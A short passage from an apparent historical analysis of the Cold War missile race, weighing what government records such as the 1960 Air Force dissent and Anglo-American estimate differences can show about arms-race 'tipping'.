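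Government records could help to separate these explanations. A state that tips does so partly because it expects its rival to react to the same news, so its officials should have discussed that reaction before deciding. The Air Force dissent of 1960 shows that at least one senior official reasoned about Soviet fears of the United States, but he was estimating how many missiles the Soviets wanted, not deciding how many the United States should build. The closest thing to a comparison is that British and American analysts read the same evidence differently. This helps to explain why the American estimates were wrong, but it cannot show whether a calmer estimate would have prevented the American build-up, because Britain was not the Soviet Union's main rival in building ICBMs.
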